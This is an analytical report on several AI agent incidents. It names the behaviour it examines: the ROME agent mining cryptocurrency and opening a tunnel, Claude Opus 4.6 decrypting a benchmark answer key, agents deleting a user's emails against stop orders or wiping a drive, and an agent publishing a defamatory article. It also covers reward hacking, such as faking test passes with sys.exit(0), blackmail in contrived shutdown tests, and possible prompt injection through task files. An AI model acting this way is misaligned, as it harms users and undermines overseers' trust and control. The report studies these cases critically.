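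The post may be a reassuring account of just one of several episodes. The last point suggests a separate, later incident. If the post is meant to describe everything in the paper, either the post or the paper is badly wrong.

The explanation is still worth taking seriously, whoever wrote it. Mining is a common form of abuse on rented servers, and Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* describes several criminal groups that targeted Alibaba's cloud in particular, using software that removed rival miners and disabled security features. A model asked about unexplained processor usage on a server could easily suspect a miner. A new sandbox might not contain one, but an agent that planted a miner and then "discovered" it would have something to report, and a badly designed test might accept the report.

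That would also explain how mining could have been rewarded. In such a task, attempts that included mining could pass more often than attempts without it, so reinforcement learning would strengthen the behavior. This would be reward hacking rather than an attempt to make money.

Something similar could have happened while the team was creating tasks. It used agents to write new exercises and build their environments, and an agent preparing a security exercise might well need to set up a suspicious process. The phrase quoted in the post would fit that job, although the post describes the model's task as an audit. Neither version explains a tunnel to a real outside computer very well, unless the agent was staging a whole attack.

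### Could someone else have been responsible?

The agent's logs are evidence against an ordinary intruder, but an outsider could have manipulated the agent. The team built its exercises from more than 20,000 GitHub projects, and any of them could have contained instructions addressed to an AI agent.

The mining might not even have required instructions in the project files. Software packages can run their own code during installation, and criminals have hidden miners in packages before. If the agent installed such a package as an ordinary part of its task, its command could have led to mining without the agent "deciding" to mine. The team wrote that the agent had initiated the tool calls and code that "led to these network actions", which would also be true if it had installed a malicious package. This explanation fits the tunnel less well, because the team says the agent itself "established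 and used" it.

Both versions account for details that the other explanations don't explain well. Somebody would have owned the wallet, had a use for the coins, and received the connection at the other end of the tunnel. Both would also explain the irregular timing if the trouble started whenever a particular project came up. However, the team later planted malicious files in its own red-team tasks, so it would be surprising if nobody had checked the affected tasks for such files, though the team didn't report doing so.

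An employee would have had the same motive and better access, and could have put instructions in a tool's description or the scaffolding rather than in the task prompt. That would have been an odd risk, since colleagues would read the records of everything the agent did. No public evidence implicates anyone.

### What did readers dispute?

The forum post about the agent wanting money called the incident the first confirmed case of a language model "going rogue for instrumental reasons" in a real setting. One reader objected to both "confirmed" and "instrumental", arguing that nobody outside the team had verified the story and that the team had neither defined "instrumental" nor justified its claim about the cause.

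The post's author replied that a competent team reading the logs could not have missed a prompt injection or an employee's mining program. Another reader answered, "I absolutely can imagine that." The second reader's position is stronger, because the team misdiagnosed the problem at first, and the report, which is about training methods, covers the incident too briefly to show how far the investigation went.

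The author also argued that the mining would count as instrumental even if the agent had lost track of its task and invented a new goal, since it would still be gathering resources for a purpose. This claim is almost impossible to disprove, because any goal would satisfy it, even one that nobody has identified. It also leaves out the possibility that the agent mined for no further purpose, as a model does when it continues a familiar sequence of commands.

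The team seems unlikely to have made up the story for attention, since the abstract doesn't mention it and two months passed before someone noticed it.

People soon began betting on whether the AI was responsible on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. The odds there are weaker evidence than they appear because of how the bets are settled. One market resolves YES if no significant evidence against the AI's responsibility has emerged by the time it closes, so it will resolve YES if nothing new comes out before 2028. A critic set up a second market that resolves YES only if significant supporting evidence emerges.

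The same beliefs about the story can justify very different odds in the two markets. Suppose a trader thinks the story has a 50% chance of being true, a 20% chance of being exposed in time if it's false, and a 10% chance of being solidly confirmed if it's true. In the first market, YES wins if the story is true or if it's false and nobody finds out, so the odds are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. In the second, YES wins only if the story is true and someone confirms it, so the odds are 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

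The answer options were also a problem. The alternatives included an outside hacker, a dishonest employee and lying by the authors. As one reader pointed out, no option covered an agent that had acted unprompted but without an instrumental reason. That explanation requires the fewest assumptions, and traders who believed it had no obvious option to bet on.

Readers also argued about whether AI wrote the passage. Someone at Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the paper through its detector. It classified most of the paper as human-written but the account of the incident as AI-written. One critic called all such detectors unreliable and showed that this one could misclassify a short paragraph written by a person. A reader who helps run the forum, and who had suspected AI writing in the passage before hearing of the result, replied that Pangram makes few mistakes.

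Even if the detector was right, that isn't evidence that the incident never happened. Many researchers use AI to translate or polish their English, and this team builds language models. But AI help with the writing would make the exact wording less informative. Readers have relied heavily on "instrumental", "proactively" and "spontaneously", and an AI writing assistant may have supplied all three, so it's unclear whether any of the researchers chose the word "instrumental", as disputes about what they meant by it assume.

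### Which records would settle it?

The team could narrow the possibilities considerably without releasing its full logs. The mining command would be the most useful thing to release, because it should show where the coins were going. A placeholder wallet copied from a manual would suggest a habit learned from text. A wallet that security companies already associate with criminals would suggest malicious software or hidden instructions, and an employee's wallet would settle the question. If the agent had created a new wallet during the attempt and saved the key, a money motive would be much more plausible. The tunnel's outside address would also help, because a public tunnelling service and a private server would suggest very different explanations.

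The next thing to check would be the text that the model wrote just before these commands. Models don't always write down what drives their behaviour, so a stated plan to earn money would not be conclusive. A note about simulating a suspicious process would strongly support the explanation posted on X.

To check for hidden instructions, investigators would need the full prompt, the task files, the tools' output and the packages the agent installed. The final reinforcement learning set had only about 2,000 tasks, and the incident presumably affected a small fraction of them. To rule out employee involvement, investigators would also need a record of who had changed the tasks and the scaffolding.

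Finding out whether reinforcement learning caused the mining would take an experiment. The team would restore the version of the model that set off the firewall and one from before that training, and run both many times on the affected tasks in a properly sealed sandbox. It would then repeat the runs with cleaned task files. If both versions mined equally often, the training did not cause the mining. If only the later version mined, the training probably was the cause. If the mining stopped once the files were clean, something in the files was responsible. The team can run this experiment only if it kept both versions of the model, and it has not said whether it did.

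## How did Claude Opus 4.6 obtain its test's answer key, and did it break a rule?

In the same week that the press picked up ROME, Anthropic reported a case involving its model Claude Opus 4.6 and, unlike the ROME team, published extracts from the model's reasoning. During a web-research test called BrowseComp, Claude twice worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Nobody has reported an instruction that forbade this, so Claude broke no known rule. But OpenAI, the test's maker, had encrypted the answers to hide them, and Claude decrypted them after writing that the question might come from a test.

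### BrowseComp and the multi-agent set-up

BrowseComp measures how well an agent can find obscure information on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human "trainers" wrote its 1,266 questions on subjects ranging from entertainment to geography. They aimed for questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers.

Agents take the test with internet access, so a readable copy of the answers anywhere online could spoil it. OpenAI therefore encrypted the questions and answers before publishing them. It also published the decryption code, which other developers need to run the test.

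Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two ways of running the test. In the single-agent version, one agent does all the searching and can use up to 10 million tokens. In the multi-agent version, an "orchestrator" divides the work among subagents, which search the web, fetch pages and run code. The orchestrator itself can only start subagents. The two decryptions happened in the multi-agent version, and Anthropic had supplied all the tools they required.

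### From research to decryption

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* gives the fullest independent account. In the main run, Claude began with ordinary research, making hundreds of searches across dozens of platforms and in twelve languages. It used about 30 million tokens without finding an answer.

Claude then changed its approach. According to Anthropic, the question's "extremely specific nature" led Claude to suspect that someone had made it up for an exam or an AI benchmark. Its first guess was GAIA, a different test of AI agents. It also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat.

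Claude then worked through a list of known benchmarks. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions and eventually sent subagents to look for BrowseComp and its decryption method. It found the method and the password in public files and wrote a short program to apply them. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file's format, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers, although it needed only one. It then checked that answer with an ordinary web search.

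One episode took about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a post on a personal website. If that was the main run, Claude used about three quarters of the tokens on ordinary research before it started looking for the test. So Claude turned to the answer key as a last resort, after a long and honest attempt.

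In the second run, Claude submitted the decrypted answer without checking it. This run would have been less useful to someone who needed a correct one, because only the key supported that answer.

Claude tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. Some copies of the file were in formats it couldn't read, and others required a login. *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attributes six failures to logins and three to file formats, which leaves seven unexplained. The Decoder also reported four cases in which Claude switched entirely from searching for the answer to searching for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

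Anthropic called this the first documented case of a model identifying a benchmark it hadn't been told about and then solving it from the answer key. The identification was new, but agents had looked up answers before. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which NIST found agents searching the web for solutions to a well-known set of hacking puzzles.

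### How often did it happen?

Anthropic calls a benchmark answer an "unintended solution" when an agent gets it from leaked or decrypted test material rather than by research. Anthropic found eleven among the 1,266 questions (0.87%) in the multi-agent version and three (0.24%) in the single-agent version.

Only two of the eleven cases, or 0.16% of the test's questions, involved recognising the test. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*, a company blog post, describes the other nine as ordinary leaks. An agent can run into a leak without suspecting that it is being tested, because a normal search can turn up a page with both the question and its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied such leaks in medical benchmarks, whose questions circulate on exam-preparation sites and forums. In one benchmark, an agent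 could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online.

Some reports applied the 0.87% figure to the wrong event. The Decoder gave it as the rate of "such cases" directly after describing the runs in which Claude searched for the benchmark, and the personal website gave it as the rate of "unconventional problem-solving". A reader would conclude that Claude had identified the test and decrypted its answers on about one question in 115, when it did so on one in 633.

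That lower figure leaves out failed attempts. With those included, Claude tried to get the answer key on 18 questions, or 1.4%. This rate better measures how inclined it was to try, because the number of successes also depended on which copies of the file it could open.

The gap between 0.87% and 0.24% is weak evidence that teams of agents are more prone to this than single agents. Anthropic describes the three single-agent cases as "additional" ones that its earlier checks had missed, so those checks may already have caught others. The numbers are also small. If both versions were equally prone to unintended solutions, 14 cases would still split at least as unevenly as eleven to three about 6% of the time. A real difference would not be surprising, though, since subagents searching in parallel have more chances to come across a leak.

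### Corrected scores

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 and for a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 lists nearly as many unintended solutions in the single-agent version as in the multi-agent one. The table's figures for answers lost are calculated from the change in score.

| Model and version | Unintended solutions | Old score | New score | Correct answers lost |
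|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, single-agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single-agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 |

For the multi-agent scores, Anthropic updated its list of blocked sites and ran the eleven questions again. Opus 4.6 got eight right the second time, three fewer than before. For the single-agent scores, Anthropic instead marked the affected answers wrong. If it had done the same for the multi-agent scores, Opus 4.6 would have scored 85.94%, still higher than its single-agent result.

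Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.6 are inconsistent by one question. The model got five of its eleven questions right on the second attempt, so it should have lost six answers and scored 82.15%, but the published score implies that it lost seven. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which may be a mistake.

The eight correct reruns suggest that Opus 4.6 could have answered most of these questions properly. They don't prove it, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it checked the reruns for new leaks. It also doesn't report whether the two questions with decrypted answers were among the eight.

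In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for five other models on tests such as BrowseComp. Between 2.1% and 11.2% of the models' runs tried to reach benchmark material. In those runs, the models answered 78% to 92% of the questions correctly when the sources were not blocked, and 47% to 76% when they were. Opus 4.6's eight out of eleven, or 73%, is near the top of the range for blocked sources. The five models' overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points, and Anthropic's correction of about a quarter of a point is near the bottom of that range.

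Memory may distort BrowseComp scores far more than leaks do. Pang and colleagues also gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no access to the web or files, and it answered up to 28% of them. A model that can already guess the answer uses the web only to confirm it, which isn't the skill BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

### Did Claude "crack" the encryption?

The blog flyingpenguin objected to The Decoder's headline that Claude had "cracked the encryption", arguing that there was hardly anything to crack. The password was in the same public file as the encrypted answers, anyone could download that file without logging in, and OpenAI's published decryption procedure takes five lines of code. The blog prefers the word "obfuscation", since the scrambling does little more than stop search engines from indexing readable answers.

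The objection is right that the decryption was easy. Claude used a published method and a published password, so it didn't have to break the cipher. A programmer could have done the same in a few minutes.

But flyingpenguin goes too far in calling Anthropic's account "disinformation". In the passages the blog quotes, Anthropic wrote that Claude "decrypted" the answers, which is the ordinary word for what it did. Claude had also already done the harder steps, inferring from a single question that it was probably taking a benchmark and then working out which one. The blog itself calls Claude's use of the second copy to get around the simple controls "the genuinely interesting finding".

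The blog also points out that the encryption didn't stop Claude, but logins did. None of the reports describes Claude trying to guess a password or get into someone's account. flyingpenguin adds that developers of later benchmarks copied OpenAI's scheme and published their own decryption scripts, so readable answers to those tests are just as easy to obtain.

### Does a test-taker need to be told?

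Anthropic did not consider the episode an alignment failure, meaning a case of a model pursuing something its developers didn't want. According to The Decoder, its reason was that nobody had restricted how Claude could search. The public evidence is consistent with there being no such rule, but outsiders can't check because the system card doesn't include the prompt Claude received.

It fits less well for barriers. Anthropic wrote of "updating the blacklist" before the reruns, so it had presumably blocked some sites from the start, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam, another test in the same system card. OpenAI's encryption was also a barrier, though a weak one. An agent can cross a barrier without force, so Claude crossed the encryption and probably the blacklist too. The unreadable file format doesn't count as a barrier, because there is no sign that anyone chose it to keep agents out.

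There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's view, since the task was to find an answer on the open web and the model found it there. A user asking the same question out of curiosity might have been glad to learn that the answer came from a published quiz. Pang and colleagues accept that using benchmark material may be fine in everyday use, even though it spoils an evaluation. An agent often can't tell whether it is being evaluated or helping a real user.

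Claude, however, suspected that it was being tested rather than helping a curious user. One of the possibilities it wrote down was that the question was designed to test "whether an AI can admit it cannot find the answer". People who set a test already have the answers and want to know whether the test-taker can find them, so reading the key makes the result useless to them. A student in an open-book exam would understand without being told that the marking scheme isn't one of the permitted books.

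Other evaluators reject such answers without asking whether a rule forbade them. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test that uses scanned financial records, counts 13 passing attempts as failures because the agents got their figures elsewhere, such as from a statute, a duplicate of a scanned volume or the benchmark's own files. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, copied a programming fix from a project's public history. Opus 4.8 broke no explicit rule, but its score showed only that it could find and copy a published answer.

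Anthropic did much the same when it corrected its scores, and it calls the software that found the eleven cases a "cheating detection pipeline". This doesn't contradict outright its view that the behaviour was within the rules, since an evaluator can cancel a result without blaming the test-taker, but "cheating" is an odd word for permitted behaviour.

If the missing instruction explained everything, adding one should have solved the problem. Kouremetis and colleagues tested this with 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles whose solutions were available online. They ran each puzzle under three prompts:

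- With no instruction about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the puzzles.
- When the prompt told them to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution, they tried on 18.6%.
- When it listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure, they tried on 8.5%.

Instructions clearly help, at least on average. But Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 22 models, tried to cheat on seven puzzles with no instruction, seven with the ordinary instruction and one with the threat, so the explicit rule in the ordinary instruction made no measured difference. The researchers ran each puzzle only once per prompt and warn that differences of up to four puzzles may be chance, so they could have missed a modest effect. Hacking puzzles may also invite cheating more than research questions do. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that a polite line in the BrowseComp prompt would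 have been enough to stop the model.

It is also unclear how far models see such shortcuts as wrong. Kouremetis and colleagues cite tests by AISI, a British government body, in which every model tried to cheat at least once. When asked afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that this was not allowed.

It seems fairest to say that Claude ignored an unwritten expectation that it had enough information to work out. The two runs closely fit what METR calls "unwanted metagaming", or acting on guesses about the evaluation. Nothing in the public accounts suggests deception, such as Claude hiding where its answers came from, but they also leave out whether its final answers disclosed the source.

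No one was hurt, and the direct damage was a handful of wrongly credited answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, therefore classes the episode as a "hazard" rather than an "incident". The label seems right, though it carries little authority because an AI system wrote the assessment and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view.

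Anthropic did say it was concerned about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially in long and expensive runs. The main run gives some grounds for that concern. Claude kept going for tens of millions of tokens, and when it couldn't read one copy of the file, it found another. The same persistence makes an agent good at research, and here it led only to a public file. Anthropic had already reported in the system card that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking the user's permission. For benchmarks, it urged researchers to treat the integrity of their tests as a continuing contest with the models rather than a problem they can solve once.

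## Which other cases was ROME reported beside, and what happened in them?

Between them, articles in Axios, Futurism and Forbes compared ROME with ten other cases, usually in a sentence or less. Several of these descriptions are misleading. One case is a wrongful-death suit alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini led a Florida man into delusions and then to suicide. That case doesn't involve an agent exceeding a task. The other nine range from an incident in a boat-racing game in 2016 to one involving a Meta researcher's inbox in February 2026.

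### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post. Axios called it "something similar" to ROME because agents there had discussed cryptocurrency and their work for humans. Within days, agents on the site had apparently founded a religion called "Crustafarianism", written manifestos against humanity and started inventing a private language.

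Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this people had directed. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work for long periods on someone's computer and accounts. An OpenClaw agent typically wakes every four hours or more, looks at the site and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and one that a person keeps prompting should not. Li measured the regularity with the coefficient of variation:

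CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.30. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

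Those shares are rough. The 15.3% is probably too low, because an agent can post irregularly without human help. If an agent posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, the gaps between its posts have a CoV of √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posted one time in five would score about 0.89 and land in the unclear group. The 54.8% may be too high, because the site went offline for about 44 hours during the study. Unless the calculation excluded the outage, an agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 would score about 1.5.

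Li also used the outage to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That supports the idea that irregular agents have attentive owners. As a second check, Li searched the posts for promotional language and other possible signs of human direction, but found no significant link with irregular timing. Li concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of influence, but the result could also mean that one of them doesn't capture human influence at all.

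The evidence about the famous posts is stronger. Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li also cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post directly as any agent.

GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, classed 87.3% of its sample as AI-generated in *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*. This is compatible with Li's results, since a person can choose the subject and leave the writing to the agent. Even the agents that nobody was directing were reading the site and posting on it, as their owners had signed them up to do.

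### The agent that looked for a job

Axios also mentioned an OpenClaw agent that "decided without prompting to find a job". But Axios' earlier report, *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026), shows that Dan Botero, head of engineering at the agent-authentication company Anon, had suggested that his agent try to get a government job. The agent needed to buy a web domain for this, so Botero gave it a virtual credit card with a limited budget and asked it to pay him back. The agent then started looking for work of any kind.

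In one week, the agent applied for 278 jobs on LinkedIn and Craigslist, and to two start-up programmes and two programming competitions. It opened a Hotmail account, a LinkedIn profile and a GitHub page, which Botero was "pretty sure" violated those companies' terms. It also tried to set up a company, found that it needed a Social Security number, and asked Botero for his, but he refused. The agent disclosed on its LinkedIn profile that it was an AI.

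A supplement company gave the agent a trial writing assignment but turned it down because the text was too obviously AI-written. *The Wild Story of "Octavius Fabrius," the World's First AI Agent* (Wilser, 2026) reports that by the time of a podcast interview with Botero, LinkedIn had taken down the profile and the agent had found a paid role.

The agent went beyond the suggestion of a government job, but Botero had given it the idea of working and a debt to repay. Earning money to repay a debt is an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, and a clearer example of one than ROME's mining, because the agent had a known use for the money.

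### The agent that attacked a programmer

Wilkins wrote in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Starts Mining Crypto to Amass Funds*, Futurism's article on ROME, that agents had recently been caught "slandering people, deleting user emails, and wiping out entire hard drives". Wilkins didn't name the cases, but three widely reported ones closely match this description.

The first case is probably that of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh had written up that task for beginners, to bring new people into the project. Matplotlib also requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. He closed the request, a step he considered routine.

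The agent responded by publishing an article about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts on the case, Shambaugh says the agent had searched through his past contributions and looked for personal information online. The article accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) noted the next day that the agent had linked to the article in the discussion of the rejected code.

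In a second post on 11 February, *Two Hours of War*, MJ Rathbun (2026) listed its next steps, which included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published.

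The operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The line comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out the word "not". The wording matters because the statement is the main evidence about what the operator did.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. It also said "Don't be an asshole", a rule the article plainly broke. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. A hostile reply to a rejection was fairly predictable if the operator wrote that line, but if the agent wrote it, the agent was partly following its own instructions.

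Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's GitHub activity, which he found continued day and night for 59 hours. The agent published the article eight hours into that period. The research and writing also came too quickly for a person, and the style was unlike the operator's.

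This evidence makes a human author very unlikely. It does much less to rule out an operator ordering the attack, because telling a running agent to hit back takes only a few seconds. The apology and the lack of further attacks make it less likely that someone was trying to cause trouble, so 75% seems reasonable. As with ROME, the full prompts would be the best evidence, and nobody outside has them.

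Shambaugh supported the 5% partly with a Tsinghua University study. He said it estimated that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots. That figure appears to be Li's 54.8%, which is the share of frequently posting agents that had irregular timing, not the share of the site's activity.

Press coverage added further fabrications when Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that an AI tool had made them up because it could not read his blog, which blocks such tools. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Ars Technica admitted using AI to produce the quotes and withdrew the article.

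The agent's article had some effect. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked straight to its blog. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, so they would have rejected the code from anyone.

### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described the email case on 23 February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started clearing the inbox without asking.

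A screenshot that Willison reproduced shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she had sent two more messages telling it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option" for removing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut down its processes.

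Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a run gets too long for that window, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a short summary. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that the summary left out Yue's instruction to wait. After that, the agent's record of the email clean-up no longer showed that it needed permission.

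Yue trusted the same arrangement because it had worked for weeks on a test inbox. But that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she had not tested whether compaction would preserve the rule.

Compaction doesn't fully explain why the agent ignored Yue's messages, since she sent them while it was deleting her emails. OpenClaw may have held the messages back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have read them and carried on, but it isn't clear from the public accounts which happened. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She told a commenter that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

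When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. This answer is poor evidence of what went wrong, even though it seems to contradict her explanation. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could say it remembered whether or not it had seen the rule while it was deleting, and models readily produce such confessions.

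The reports also disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent's own message mentioned "hundreds of emails", some of which were only archived. The entry *Summer Yue* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, uses the more cautious "tried to delete". Hundreds of emails is more plausible than the entire inbox, because the commands in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on the keep list. Most email services also keep deleted messages for a while, so she may have lost little or nothing permanently.

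If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to move or delete it, this would not have happened, because compaction could not have removed that limit.

### The wiped drive

The third phrase in Wilkins' article fits an incident on 27 November 2025 involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool with a built-in agent. A user known publicly as Tassos M was making a program to sort photographs by rating. According to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, he asked the agent to clear the project's cache, which holds temporary files, while the tool was in its more autonomous "Turbo mode".

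According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran the command `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the request for confirmation. The last part is the location to remove, where the agent had entered the whole D: drive instead of the cache folder. Most of the files could not be recovered, and Google said it was investigating.

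TechRadar called Tassos a developer, but in a Register article that the AI Incident Database reprints, he said he wasn't one and knew only a little web programming. His inexperience makes the case more worrying, since a professional would be more likely to keep backups and notice a dangerous setting. The incident was apparently not a one-off, as a user's post titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's forum reported a similar loss of a C: drive in July 2026.

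### Tests and training experiments

In its report on ROME, Axios wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 could conceal its intentions and act to keep itself alive. Semafor reported ROME alongside research in which AIs tried to blackmail users to avoid shutdown. Neither mentioned that researchers had built the situations to provoke this behaviour.

In the best-known test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or resort to blackmail, and it often chose blackmail. Shambaugh notes that Anthropic called such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. They can show what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would act that way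 at work.

Forbes compared ROME with three older examples of reward hacking, which TechRound summarised. The oldest is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the agent circled in one spot, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. The agent had only a score to maximise, and the score didn't measure what its designers wanted. It wasn't a language model and had no instructions in words.

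In the second example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that some models had learned to make unfinished tests look like passes. They ended the test program early with the command `sys.exit(0)`, which reports a zero to whatever started the program. Zero means that nothing went wrong. Anthropic had trained these models to reward hack, so they show how such cheating works but not how common it is.

In the third example, METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked "by far the most" of the leading models tested that year. The model also cheated often in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

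TechRound then explained ROME's behavior the same way, writing that the agent had found that extra computing power and network access improved its score. The boat in CoastRunners visibly gained points as it circled, but the ROME team did not report that the extra computing power or network access raised the agent's score.

### Which agents exceeded their instructions in ordinary use?

| Case | Setting | Exceeded instructions unprompted? |
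|---|---|---|
| Yue's emails | Ordinary use | Yes |
| Antigravity | Ordinary use | Yes, apparently by mistake |
| MJ Rathbun | Ordinary use, which the operator called a social experiment | Probably |
| Botero's agent | A trial of new software | Partly: he had suggested a job and asked for repayment |
| Moltbook | Public site for agents | Not shown |
| Claude Opus 4 | Tests built to provoke misbehaviour | Not in ordinary use |
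| CoastRunners | Training in a game | Not in ordinary use |
| Faked test passes | Training experiment | Not in ordinary use |
| OpenAI's o3 | Tests by METR | Not in ordinary use |

Yue's case is the clearest because she published her instruction and the agent did what the instruction prohibited, with her real email. The agent may not have known it was breaking a rule, at least until she first told it to stop. Antigravity's agent went much further beyond its task and did more lasting damage, but a wrong folder address is enough to explain what it did. METR's overreach scale counts only what an agent does knowingly, so neither case would necessarily score high.

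MJ Rathbun's attack is harder to explain as a mistake, because the agent researched a particular person and published an argument against him after he got in its way. If nobody told it to do this, the attack is the most serious of the cases that occurred in ordinary use. But the evidence that nobody did is largely the word of an anonymous operator, who has an obvious reason to deny involvement.

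## How did a passage in a technical report become a news story?

Hardly anyone noticed the passage about the tunnel and the mining for two months, until the head of an AI start-up posted it on X in early March 2026. News sites picked it up over the next few days. Neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately responded to Axios or The Block. Reporters had only two paragraphs of the paper and an unverified X post attributed to Alibaba to work from. Most of them described the agent's actions fairly accurately but got its reasons wrong. A few commentators also added events that the team had never reported.

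### Two months of little notice

The passage was public by 4 January, on page 15 of the paper, under the heading "Safety-Aligned Data Composition". One commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, the forum post that attributed a financial motive to the agent, asked why the story had taken so long to come out. Another replied that people skim such safety sections because most are boilerplate, and that the developers weren't among the best-known AI companies. This explanation is probably right, since the paper's title gives no hint of a security incident.

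Alexander Long, founder and CEO of Pluralis Research, a start-up working on decentralised AI, noticed the passage. Weiss (2025) gave him the same title a year earlier in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. The Block reported that Long had shared the passage on X, describing it as an "insane sequence of statements".

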